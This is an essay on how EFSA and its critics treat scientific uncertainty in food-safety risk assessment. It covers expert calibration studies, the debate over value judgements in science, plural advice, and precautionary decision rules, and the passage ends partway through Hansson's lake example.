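
Other fields have taken up these grades. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend them to researchers who test whether hiring software treats groups of applicants fairly. Evaluators would give a range of probabilities and describe the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. They stress that the grade does not measure the quality of the work. A careful team with little data should report weak knowledge, but its assessment may still be better than one based on plenty of data and hidden assumptions.

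### A wider range instead of a grade

When evidence is thin, EFSA's answer is a wider range of probabilities, which is also its answer to the charge of false precision. Benford and colleagues also accept a wider range when the experts' field is less relevant to the question. The well-informed feed assessor might give a range of 45–55%. The other assessor could not rule out any part of 0–100% and would report that she cannot answer.

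For this pair, EFSA's approach seems better than reporting 50% with a note that knowledge is weak. The second assessor's 50% came only from the way the official put the question, so he can't learn anything about the feed from it. If he had asked her to choose between "over the limit", "just under it" and "well under it", she would still have had no preference and would have said 33%.

Benford and colleagues also distrust separate grades of evidence. More evidence does not always reduce uncertainty, because a new study may reveal a problem that nobody had considered. Two experiments of the same size and quality can leave different margins of error. An official told only that the evidence is strong still does not know how likely harm is. Benford and colleagues conclude that measures of evidence and agreement may mislead if assessors use them alone, though they can help a panel arrive at a probability.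 Aven, who wants officials to receive the grade together with the probability, can accept most of this.

To some extent, the UN climate panel already combines probabilities with judgments of the knowledge behind them. Under guidance that Benford and colleagues cite as an example, its authors choose one of five levels of confidence based on the evidence and the agreement among experts. They add a probability when confidence is high.

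### What officials can read from the width of a range

An official cannot safely infer weak knowledge from a wide range. Benford and colleagues note that assessors may give one because they cannot be more exact or because a rough answer was enough. A panel that had good evidence for 0.3% might report "less than 5%" if it knew that officials would accept anything under 5%, and so might a panel that struggled to rule out 6%. An official who may later tighten the limit to 1% needs to know which kind of panel produced the figure. One sentence in the report would be enough to explain this, and it would in effect be a statement about the strength of knowledge.

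Adding a grade can lead an official to count weak evidence twice. Suppose a panel gives a 1–3% probability that an additive causes harm and grades its knowledge as weak, and the official will accept up to 5%. If the panel has already widened its range to allow for the weak evidence, any further caution counts the same weakness again. If it has not, 1–3% misstates what its members believe, and the official should ask them for a corrected range. Aven's two-part test gives no way to distinguish these cases, and an official who followed it might refuse the additive in both.

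Assessors cannot calculate with grades either. They can add two bounds on a probability, but they have no such rule for combining strong knowledge about exposure with weak knowledge about the safe dose. If a panel gave the whole assessment the lower grade, a trivial input with poor data would count as much as the input on which the conclusion depends.

An official cannot tell from a range or a grade what to do about weak knowledge. "Weak" could mean that a panel has one bad rat study, which a laboratory could replace within a year. It could also mean that two groups of toxicologists disagree after reading the same good studies, and more rat studies would not help resolve that. The useful information is in the explanation of why the knowledge is weak. EFSA already requires a description of the main sources of uncertainty, and most of Aven's questions would improve that description whether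 or not anyone turned the answers into a grade.

A range can therefore replace a grade if the panel explains the range's width and actually widens the range when the evidence is poor. Whether experts widen their ranges in such cases is an empirical question.

Sahlin and Troffaes, who defend EFSA, argue in *A note on EFSA's ongoing efforts to increase transparency of uncertainty* that because there is no single true uncertainty, an analysis should be judged by its logic and not by how things turned out. This is right for a single assessment, since a panel that gave harm a 10% probability has not made a mistake just because harm occurs. But if harm occurred in half of the cases where a panel gave it a 10% probability, officials would stop trusting the panel's probabilities, however good its logic.

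### Narrow ranges that disagree

Stirling's *Keep It Complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, gives reason to think that published ranges are too narrow. It charts the results of 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Individual studies reported narrow ranges, but results for the same technology varied by orders of magnitude across studies, so an official could have found a respectable study to support almost any ranking of the options.

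If ten studies each gave a 90% range for the same quantity and no two of the ranges overlapped, at most one could contain the true value. About nine should contain it if the ranges were as reliable as stated.

The energy studies, however, did not all estimate the same quantity. Two studies of nuclear power could both be correct if one included the risk of a major accident and the other did not, just as some pesticide studies counted damage to bees and others did not. Stirling's chart is therefore better evidence against relying on a single study than against any author's judgement of uncertainty. An official who read one narrow range would still not have known how much it depended on the choices behind it. Testing how well experts judge their own uncertainty requires asking them all the same question and comparing their responses with the correct answer.

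### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, who found the passage in Knight that EFSA quotes, has spent decades doing this. Colson and Cooke (2017) describe the method in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Analysts ask a panel of experts two sets of questions. The target questions are ones that a client needs answered and existing data cannot settle. The calibration questions come from the same field, but the analysts know the answers or soon will, and the experts do not.

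For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle value, and a 5% chance that it is above the high value. The range from low to high should then contain the truth 90% of the time. For example, a panel of 48 experts for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016, when the correct number was 200.

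The analysts then calculate how probable the expert's misses would be if her ranges were as reliable as she says. With ten questions, she should miss about once. If four answers fall outside her ranges, the chance of doing that badly or worse through bad luck is only 1.3%. By convention, an expert fails if the figure is below 5%. (The actual test also checks how often the truth falls on each side of her middle value.)

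An expert could pass by giving very wide ranges, so analysts also reward narrow ones. They multiply the score for accuracy by a score for informativeness, and use the product to weight each expert's answers to the target questions. Accuracy counts for much more than informativeness, and experts who fail the test often get no weight.

Most experts fail when their probabilities are tested for statistical accuracy. *Expert Elicitation*, a 2018 review by Colson and Cooke, covered 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the test at the 5% level.

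Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, reanalysed the same 49 studies, with 6,864 separate estimates, to see whether the result depended on the test. On the standard test, 27% of experts passed. On four alternatives, between 17% and 62% passed, depending on the test and on how the analysts filled in the curve between an expert's stated values. Pass rates were highest on the tests least sensitive to overconfidence. Overconfidence was the most common fault, with too many true values falling outside the experts' ranges altogether.

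The standard test is lenient because it has so few questions. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 75% of the time is overconfident, but on a simple count of misses, where four or more out of ten is a fail, she would fail only about 22% of the time. Some of the experts who passed were probably overconfident too.

This weakens EFSA's reply to Aven. Its advice that experts widen their ranges when evidence is thin is sensible, but most of the experts in these studies did not widen them enough, even though the analysts had asked them directly for their uncertainty. EFSA does recommend training and formal procedures to counter such biases. But there is no evidence in the record that a grade would have done better, and an expert who is too sure of her range may also be too sure of her assumptions.

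### Panels do better than their members

Combining experts' judgments helps a great deal if analysts do it properly. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 for some quantity and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very improbable but which is narrow enough to suggest excellent knowledge. If the analyst averages the probabilities instead, the result covers both ranges, and an official can see that the experts disagree. Colson and Cooke report that combinations made by averaging the ends failed the accuracy test in 18 of the 33 studies.

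Averaging the experts' probabilities with equal weights worked well. Cooke and colleagues found that these combinations had an average accuracy score of 0.54, compared with 0.5 for a perfectly accurate assessor. So a panel of mostly overconfident people can still produce ranges of about the right width, because they err in different directions.

Cooke's weights improve on this mainly by narrowing the ranges. To compare the two approaches fairly, analysts hold back some of the calibration questions, work out the weights from the rest and test the weighted panel on the questions held back. With ten questions, for example, there are 45 ways to hold back two. On the combined score for accuracy and informativeness, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 earlier studies and in 42 of the 49. Performance weights had a slightly lower average accuracy score, at 0.43, but gave considerably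 more informative ranges. Rongen and colleagues also found that performance weights did better on four of their five measures of accuracy.

Some people are evidently better than others at judging what they do not know. To test whether the best experts had just been lucky, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each imaginary expert a random mixture of real experts' answers. If differences in performance were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was there in 20.

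Cooke is an author of all these reviews, so results from other groups are useful. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared many ways of combining forecasts on three data sets. Most performed about equally well, and most beat the simple average or the median. These results support using a more careful method than either of those, though not Cooke's weights in particular.

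The newest work is mostly a warning about single best guesses. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that averaging experts' middle values is only slightly better than picking an expert at random. For the ground beef question, that average was 533, while the middle value of the combined probabilities was close to the true value of 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that very large errors are so common among such guesses that their average may not converge as more are included. One wild guess can outweigh dozens of good ones. Officials who ask a panel only for its best estimate are therefore likely to get a worse estimate and no indication of the uncertainty.

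Cooke also found that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs. This casts doubt on Aven's use of agreement as a sign of strong knowledge. But Aven asks for agreement between different schools, which is harder to achieve and may be a better sign of knowledge than agreement among colleagues who trained together.

The other criteria could be tested in a similar way. Panels would grade their knowledge as "weak" or "strong" for each calibration question, and analysts would count how often the truth fell outside the experts' ranges. If this happened more often when knowledge was graded "weak", the experts would not have widened those ranges enough, and officials would have good reason to want the grade. If it happened equally often for both grades, the width of the ranges would already convey what the grade was meant to add.

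EFSA's panels usually reach consensus through discussion rather than a formula. The agency's 2014 guidance on eliciting expert knowledge includes Cooke's method, but also the Sheffield method, in which experts write down private judgements, discuss them and then agree on one distribution. Benford and colleagues warn that groups tend to be overconfident in consensus judgements, and that consensus should not mean compromise. The good record of averaged probabilities does not show that a single narrow range agreed through discussion is reliable.

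### From known answers to unknown ones

Analysts usually cannot check the target questions, since clients turn to experts because the data do not exist. As Colson and Cooke acknowledge, analysts therefore have to test the method on calibration questions they held back. This shows that experts who did well on eight questions about food contamination tend to do well on two more, but not that they will do well on the question the client is paying for.

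Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts differ because of something peculiar to the calibration questions, the results might not extend to the questions of interest. They also found that the weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, there were 560 ways to choose 13 of the questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these choices, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to all of the weight. The evidence therefore supports the general method more strongly than the particular weights in any one study.

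How far an expert's good record extends depends on why she did well. A food microbiologist who has seen thousands of test results knows roughly how often *Salmonella* turns up and how much the rate varies from year to year. That knowledge would help her predict the rate in next year's chicken samples, but it would help much less with the long-term effects of releasing a modified microbe, because she has never seen the outcome of such a release. She might be just as cautious about both questions, but she could not work out from caution alone how wide to make her range.

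Calibration questions are also limited to quantities that somebody has managed to measure within a few months or years. This excludes most questions whose answers take decades to emerge, or on which scientists still dispute how to measure the answer. Stirling and other critics think numbers are least reliable on these questions. An expert's success with measurable quantities is some evidence that she is honest about her uncertainty, and a reason to prefer her to a colleague who fails. But her record is little evidence of how often whole fields have been wrong about new technologies.

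Small probabilities are harder still to check. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, panels answered between 7 and 17 calibration questions, which is enough to reveal poor 90% ranges. But regulators often want to know whether the probability of harm is below 1%. Suppose a panel gives 1% to each of 100 independent harms, when the right figure is 3%. The chance that no more than two of the harms will occur is 42%, and that result would give officials no reason to doubt the panel. To tell 1% from 3% fairly reliably, they would need more than 200 similar questions with known answers.

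## Value judgements and the politics of a single number

When EFSA's assessors report a 3% probability that an additive causes harm, instead of calling it safe, they leave officials to decide whether 3% is acceptable. This seems to keep science and values separate, even if the probability is inaccurate.

The separation has a democratic purpose. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, describes it as part of a "neutral advisor ideal". Voters choose politicians partly for their values but do not choose toxicologists, so if an expert's own tolerance for risk influences the advice, it influences the decision without voters having a say. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois gave a further reason for the separation in 1898, arguing that the public would trust science enough to act on it only if scientists sought nothing but the truth.

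### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot keep values out of their work. The usual arguments are that scientists choose their topics and have personal biases. Rudner thought these arguments were weak, because an opponent can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts and that good scientists resist their biases.

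Rudner's own argument is about accepting hypotheses, which he considered a central part of science. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked the question in that form.

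Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should only report how probable hypotheses are, and should not accept or reject them.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor is considering it for children, and a vet is considering it for pet monkeys. Suppose that infecting a child is 1,000 times as bad as throwing away a good batch, and that infecting a monkey is 20 times as bad. If *p* is the probability of live virus, it is better to use the batch when

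*p* × (loss from an infection) < (1 − *p*) × (loss from wasting a good batch).

The doctor should therefore use the batch only if *p* is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, while the vet should use it if *p* is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. If *p* is 1%, the vet should use the batch and the doctor should not. Both can decide correctly if the scientist reports 1%, but simply declaring the batch clean or contaminated would mislead one of them. Applying the stricter standard to everyone would make the vet waste a useful batch.

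Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 1% thereby accepts the hypothesis that it is 1%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

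De Finetti's understanding of probability makes Jeffrey's answer more convincing. If 1% is simply how strongly an assessor believes something, she can report it much as she would report a preference, without first deciding that she has enough evidence for it. A panel of a dozen experts, however, has no shared degree of belief until its members settle on one. EFSA's 2021 *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring of atypical scrapie* acknowledges that its probability ranges did not come from precise calculations. The working group reached them by consensus after discussing the results.

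Jeffrey's reply also does not cover the routine assessments in which EFSA concludes only that a product raises no concern. In these assessments, the assessors accept a hypothesis in the way Rudner described, and they make the value judgement themselves unless officials have set the level of practical certainty in advance.

### Fitting a belief to a scale

The philosopher Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion without assuming that scientists must accept hypotheses. Advisers must express their beliefs in a form officials can use, and that form may not fit the beliefs exactly. Steele also repaired Rudner's second argument by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. An assessor may have no choice about what she privately believes, but publishing a probability is an act, and people may suffer if it misleads officials.

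EFSA's probability scale shows how value judgements could affect a panel's estimate. The scale has one band for 1–5% ("extremely unlikely") and another for 5–10% ("very unlikely"). Suppose a panel thinks that any figure from 3% to 8% would be a reasonable probability of harm from an additive, and officials have said they will accept anything under 5%. They will approve the additive if the panel chooses the lower band and refuse it if the panel chooses the upper one. The evidence does not clearly favour either band, but members who think that poisoning consumers is worse than keeping a harmless product off the market have a value-based reason to choose the upper one.

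EFSA has a good answer to this example, because it does not confine assessors to the bands. The panel can report 3–8%, and officials will see that their limit falls within that range. But the panel still has to decide how wide to make the range. If some members think 2% or 12% is just about credible, the panel could report 2–12%, which is less likely to mislead officials but also less useful to them.

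The panel could make most of these choices by asking which report would bring the officials' beliefs closest to its own. This question is about communication, so the panel can answer it without considering whether the additive should be on the market. Where two reports would do equally well, the panel could follow a fixed rule, such as always reporting both bands when in doubt. Steele is right that some value judgements would remain, since whoever wrote the rule would have to decide how cautious advice should be. But EFSA can keep these judgements small and make them in public, with the officials' agreement, before anyone knows which products they will affect.

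EFSA's working groups do use the scale. In the agency's 2024 opinion on the *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, a model calculated the uncertainty about how much infectivity the bones of one infected animal would pass on to gelatine. The working group then considered the sources of uncertainty the model left out, reached an overall judgement by consensus, and reported it as a range from the scale followed by the matching words. A reader could not tell from the range whether one member had wanted a higher band and given way.

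### Judgements made before anyone gives a probability

Values can influence a probability before a panel writes it down. Roussos notes that Heather Douglas, another philosopher, identified a role for them in choosing methods and classifying evidence. Her best-known case is a 1978 study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists had to decide which slides of the rats' livers showed tumours. Some slides were borderline, and when a group funded by the paper industry re-examined the slides in 1990, it counted fewer cancers than earlier reviewers had. A pathologist who is especially worried about missing a carcinogen will classify more of the borderline slides as tumours. An assessor who later calculates a probability from the counts may not know that anyone made such a choice.

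EFSA's method can allow for this if the assessors know about it. They could treat the disagreement over the slides as another source of uncertainty and widen their range to cover both sets of counts. The individual pathologists' values would then matter less.

Widening the range does not help with the choice of question. Speakers at the AAP conference (2026), a meeting of Australasian philosophers, argued that reporting probabilities does not secure the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted. He assumed that policymakers bring scientists a ready-made hypothesis. In practice, the speakers said, scientists also help decide which policies, possible facts and outcomes are worth considering, and even help assign numbers to how good or bad the outcomes are. Their main example was the work of the UN climate panel.

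Roussos lists similar roles, from warning about a problem to proposing solutions such as carbon capture. Officials cannot ask how likely a possible solution is to work if they have never heard of it.

Scientists can help frame a decision without taking it over. To assess whether a pesticide is safe for honeybees, EFSA needed to know how much harm to a colony was too much. It described several ways to set a limit, and in 2021 the EU's agriculture ministers settled on a 10% reduction in colony size. EFSA's scientists did much to shape the choice, but because they offered several options, the ministers could make the value judgement themselves.

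### Why Stirling distrusts one agreed figure

Stirling's political objection is that whoever controls the framing can control the figure. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* argues that every risk assessment involves values, because someone has to set the level of protection, weigh one kind of harm against another and balance harms against benefits. Interests on all sides try to present their own framing as the scientific one, and Stirling argues that established interests are the most likely to succeed because they can already influence regulators. If a committee must agree on one figure, a company that gets its framing adopted has won the argument, and officials may never learn that the question could be framed differently.

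Stirling therefore wants advice to be "plural and conditional". Experts would report several reasonable conclusions and state which assumptions and values each one depends on. Officials would have to choose among them openly and could not claim that the decision followed from the science alone.

One of Stirling's examples is multicriteria mapping, an interview method he tried out in the late 1990s with Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch UK. They asked twelve participants from opposing sides of the argument over genetically modified (GM) crops to compare ways of growing oilseed rape in Britain. The options included organic farming, conventional farming and GM crops under several kinds of control, and participants could add others. Each participant chose criteria, such as effects on wildlife or cost, scored every option under both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and then gave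 each criterion a weight. The researchers added up the weighted scores and charted each person's results separately.

Here is a simplified example in which a farmer and a conservationist agree on every score, where 100 is best.

| | GM rape | Organic rape |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife score | 30–60 | 70–90 |
| Cost score | 80–90 | 20–40 |
| Farmer's total (wildlife 20%, cost 80%) | 70–84 | 30–50 |
| Conservationist's total (wildlife 80%, cost 20%) | 40–66 | 60–80 |
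| Total with equal weights | 55–75 | 45–65 |

The farmer prefers GM oilseed rape under any of the assumptions. The conservationist prefers organic rape unless the GM crop does about as well as possible and the organic one about as badly as possible. More research on wildlife or costs would probably not resolve their disagreement, because it is about weights. A committee that took a position midway between them would slightly favour GM rape. If it published only that ranking, officials would not know that different weights could reverse it.

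Participants in the real exercise gave their own scores as well as weights, and their rankings differed widely. Twelve hand-picked people cannot show how many members of the public hold each view, but Stirling and Mayer wanted to find out what the disagreement was about.

Stirling's other example is the British government's 2003 review of the science of GM crops, on whose panel he sat. For each topic, such as food safety or effects on wildlife, the panel described the range of views, the quality of the evidence, the points on which scientists agreed and the gaps in their knowledge, rather than trying to reach a single verdict on the technology. It still reached some firm conclusions. It judged the risk to human health from the GM crops then on sale to be very low, was more concerned about farmland wildlife, and advised officials to consider each crop separately. The government did so in 2004,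 when it also had results from large field trials. It opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape tested in the trials but was willing to allow a GM maize under certain conditions.

Other philosophers have proposed similar arrangements. Martin Carrier proposes that experts offer several policy packages and state the values behind each. *On elephants and octopuses*, a paper on models of pluralistic advice, discusses a proposal by Stephen John in which different groups of scientists advise from different perspectives, such as health or participation in society. Politicians then decide which perspective takes priority. John's groups do not have to disclose their values, which makes the scheme easier to run. But an official who does not know the values behind a piece of advice may find it hard to judge how much weight to give it.

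Plural advice works less well when experts disagree about facts. If one toxicologist thinks harm is 1% likely and another thinks it is 20% likely, an official who hears both can simply pick the one that suits him. In Cooke's studies, averages of experts' probabilities were usually more reliable than individual experts' probabilities, so the official would probably do better with the average, 10.5%, than with the figure he prefers. He should also see both figures, since a gap that wide suggests more research might be worth paying for.

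Powerful interests can also exploit plural advice. A company that cannot control a committee's single conclusion may be able to get its own view onto the list of reasonable ones by paying for a study. It was enough for tobacco companies that the scientific argument about cancer seemed to continue. Stirling's insistence on conditions gives some protection if experts leave out views whose assumptions nobody can defend. But somebody must decide which views to leave out, and established interests will try to influence that decision too.

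### How far EFSA can go

Benford and colleagues answer that involving stakeholders in questions of value is a matter for decision-makers and outside EFSA's remit. EFSA could not have run Stirling's mapping exercise to decide how much farmland birds matter. The Commission or a national government could run it, and then ask EFSA for a probability under each framing it produced. EFSA's method allows such conditional advice, but its assessors depend on officials to ask for it.

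EFSA also answers that numbers expose disagreements that words like "low" conceal. This is true while the panel is deliberating, but once its members have agreed on a range, the range can conceal their disagreement as well as any word could. A range of 1–10% might mean that every member was unsure, or that half said 1–2% and the other half 8–10%.

EU law makes some scientific disagreement public. Article 38 of the General Food Law requires EFSA to publish minority opinions together with the opinions its panels adopt. Under Article 30, if EFSA and another scientific body cannot resolve a disagreement, they must publish a joint document that explains the contentious issues. In 2023 EFSA set the tolerable daily intake of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, at 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment put it at 200 nanograms, a thousand times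 higher. The two bodies published an account of why they differed, so officials could see which scientific choices produced the gap instead of receiving a compromise figure that neither body believed.

### The fear that openness helps precaution

Lofstedt and Bouder (2017) have the opposite worry to Stirling's. In *Evidence based uncertainty analysis*, they fear that EFSA will say too much about uncertainty. They expect campaigners and sympathetic academics to treat each admission of doubt as a reason to regulate by hazard (whether something could cause harm at all) instead of risk (how likely it is to do so at realistic exposures). EFSA might then unintentionally undermine the risk-based advice that the EU founded it to give.

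They support this with studies of public opinion. Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic found that many people simply wanted to know whether a substance was safe, and that some thought an agency that discussed uncertainty was incompetent or dishonest. In one sample, 65% said they would assume the worst when scientists disagreed about an environmental health issue. Another study found that uncertainty about pesticides and genetic modification could make them seem more dangerous to people who felt they had little control over their exposure.

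Lofstedt and Bouder also doubt that EFSA needs to be more open to win trust. After the BSE crisis, no more than 12% of EU citizens trusted their national food regulators, but by 2010 about 64% trusted national and European food agencies to provide accurate information. They accept that the British government would have lost less trust over BSE if it had been more honest about the uncertainty. They want EFSA to test its messages on the public before using them. They warn that EFSA may be reluctant to change its approach if the results are bad, because it has worked on the subject for more than ten years.

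The psychologist Magda Osman supported them in *Making a meal out of uncertainty*, which urged caution about extending EFSA's procedures to other European agencies and about presenting scientific uncertainty to the public.

The evidence for a shift towards precaution is thin. Lofstedt and Bouder base their article partly on 51 interviews with policymakers and regulators, but they quote none of them. The opinion studies concern how the public reacts, not what officials do. In Lofstedt and Bouder's own examples of interest groups exploiting uncertainty, opponents of climate policy have used scientific doubt to delay regulation, while campaigners have used it to demand bans on chemicals that disrupt hormones. Either side can evidently use an admission of uncertainty, and it is hard to predict which will gain.

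Probabilities might weaken the case for precaution in some disputes. If a panel says only that harm is uncertain, a campaigner can demand a ban whether the probability of harm is 0.1% or 20%. If the panel says 0.1%, the campaigner has to explain why that is too high. EFSA replied similarly during its consultation on the 2015 draft, saying that better information about the degree of uncertainty would reduce the problems its critics feared. But a product that assessors used to call safe may fare worse once they call it 95–99% certain to be safe.

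Sahlin and Troffaes call the worry about precaution valid but deny that it is a reason to keep uncertainty from decision-makers. They think Lofstedt and Bouder conflate what assessors tell the Commission with what a press office tells the public. The two can differ, and assessors must describe the uncertainty before anyone can decide how to communicate it. Sahlin and Troffaes doubt that the public, even if it prefers officials who sound certain, would accept officials making decisions without information that affects public safety. They also ask what would happen to an agency if people found out that it had hidden its doubts. They do agree that EFSA should test its messages first.

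EFSA cannot keep the two audiences entirely apart, because it publishes its assessments. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) report in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that it produces more than 500 assessments and reports a year, only about a tenth of them with press releases or similar material. The rest probably have few readers outside the companies, campaigners and specialists who follow the subject. Lofstedt and Bouder cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that these expert outsiders gain most from transparency. Someone is therefore likely to use a published range for their own ends, but companies and campaigners can also both check the agency's reasoning.

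### What stated uncertainty does to trust

Experiments give some support to Sahlin and Troffaes on trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. People read short, news-like texts about subjects such as climate change and immigration. Some texts gave a figure alone, and others also expressed the uncertainty about it, in words or as a numerical range. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Their existing opinions affected how far they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

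*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, with 10,519 people, that tested ranges around COVID-19 statistics. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect how much people trusted the source. That is encouraging for an agency worried about its reputation. Words did worse in the earlier experiments, which gives EFSA another reason to prefer numbers.

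However, the people in these experiments read ranges around statistics such as case numbers, which researchers count or estimate. A statement that an additive has a 1–10% probability of causing harm instead expresses a panel's belief about a danger to the reader. People might trust the panel as much as before and still stop eating the food. Hart and colleagues say the evidence on how best to communicate uncertainty is limited, and they recommend studying how to explain subjective probabilities to laypeople.

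They also want decision-makers to take part in this research, because the way assessors express uncertainty may change what officials conclude. Researchers could test Lofstedt and Bouder's main fear directly by giving officials the same assessment with and without a probability range and comparing how often the officials chose to restrict the product.

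## Precautionary decisions with and without probabilities

An official who reads that an additive has a 1–10% probability of causing harm still needs a way to decide whether to restrict it. The versions of the precautionary principle that governments have agreed on give less guidance on this than either supporters or opponents tend to think.

### The official wordings

According to Stirling, more states have accepted Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) than any other version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" must not treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". An official could still decide not to restrict a product because the harm seemed too unlikely or the restriction too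 expensive.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents alongside the Rio text. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. They did not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective.

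The EU's own guide, *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), is closer to the Rio Declaration. It covers cases where the evidence is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain. According to the policy brief *Precautionary principle* (2019), officials need "reasonable grounds for concern" and should start from a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and identifies the uncertainty at each stage.

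The European Commission says that any precautionary measure must be proportionate to the level of protection officials have chosen and consistent with similar measures. Officials must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure when new data arrive. They may keep it in place while the data remain incomplete and they consider the risk too high to impose on society. They may also make a company responsible for producing the missing evidence.

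A probability from EFSA fits easily into this procedure, since the Commission wants a scientific evaluation first and leaves officials to decide whether the risk is too high. The European Court of Justice also expects a comprehensive risk assessment before officials apply the precautionary principle, according to *Managing the Pandemic*, an article on Italy's response to COVID-19.

### Precaution before the decision

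The Commission treats precaution as something officials do after the risk assessment is finished. Stirling objects that precaution should change the assessment itself. In his account, it is a way of gathering wider knowledge before anyone decides, and no wording could make it a decision rule that is sufficient on its own.

Assessors who followed his approach would search for blind spots, consider a product's whole life and compare the product with possible substitutes. They would consult people outside the specialist disciplines, such as birdwatchers who know about fish stocks. They would also treat some measurable properties, including how long a substance lasts and whether it builds up in living things, as warning signs even when nobody knew of any harm.

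That last suggestion might have helped with CFCs. An assessor in the 1930s who counted their persistence as a warning sign could have recommended monitoring the gases without any idea of what they would do to ozone.

Stirling stresses that precaution can lead to measures other than a ban, such as mandatory labels, licences, monitoring or compensation for victims. He admits that his approach takes more time and money than an ordinary risk assessment, so he proposes a screening step that reserves it for the cases that need it. But officials must still stop gathering knowledge at some point and choose what to do.

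### One restriction, three rules

Suppose a pesticide might cause harm costing 1,000 units, and a restriction costing 20 units would prevent that harm completely. EFSA's panel puts the probability of harm at 0.5–10%.

The usual rule is to minimise the expected loss, which is the loss from each outcome multiplied by its probability. Without the restriction, the expected loss is between 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 and 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. With it, the loss is 20. The two options break even when

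*p* × 1,000 = 20,

so *p* is 2%. Officials should restrict the pesticide if the probability is higher than that and leave it on the market if it is lower. The panel's range includes both possibilities. Officials could take the midpoint, 5.25%, and restrict, but the panel has given them no reason to think 5.25% more credible than 1%.

Maximin does not use probabilities. Officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means restricting the pesticide, because a loss of 20 is better than a loss of 1,000.

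Minimax regret also uses no probabilities, but it compares each outcome with the best officials could have achieved had they known the facts. If the pesticide is harmful, leaving it on the market costs 1,000 when a restriction would have cost 20, so the regret is 980. If it is harmless, the restriction was unnecessary and the regret is the 20 it cost. Officials choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again the restriction.

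| | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Leave on the market | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 980 |

The two rules disagree when the restriction costs between 500 and 1,000. Maximin favours it at any cost below 1,000, while minimax regret favours it only below 500, the cost at which the greatest regret is the same for both options. Someone minimising expected loss would make the same choices if the probability of harm were 100% and 50%, respectively. So an official who refuses to use a probability because nobody knows it still chooses as if it were very high. If the restriction cost 400, both rules would recommend it, although the panel thinks the expected loss from leaving the pesticide unrestricted is at most 100.

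It is also not obvious which of the two rules is the precautionary one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Officials could add iron acetate, but it would harm animals that drink the water. That harm counts as a loss of 5, and the death of the lake as a loss of 12. Some scientists think the treatment would save the lake, some think the lake will recover without it, and others think the lake will die either way.

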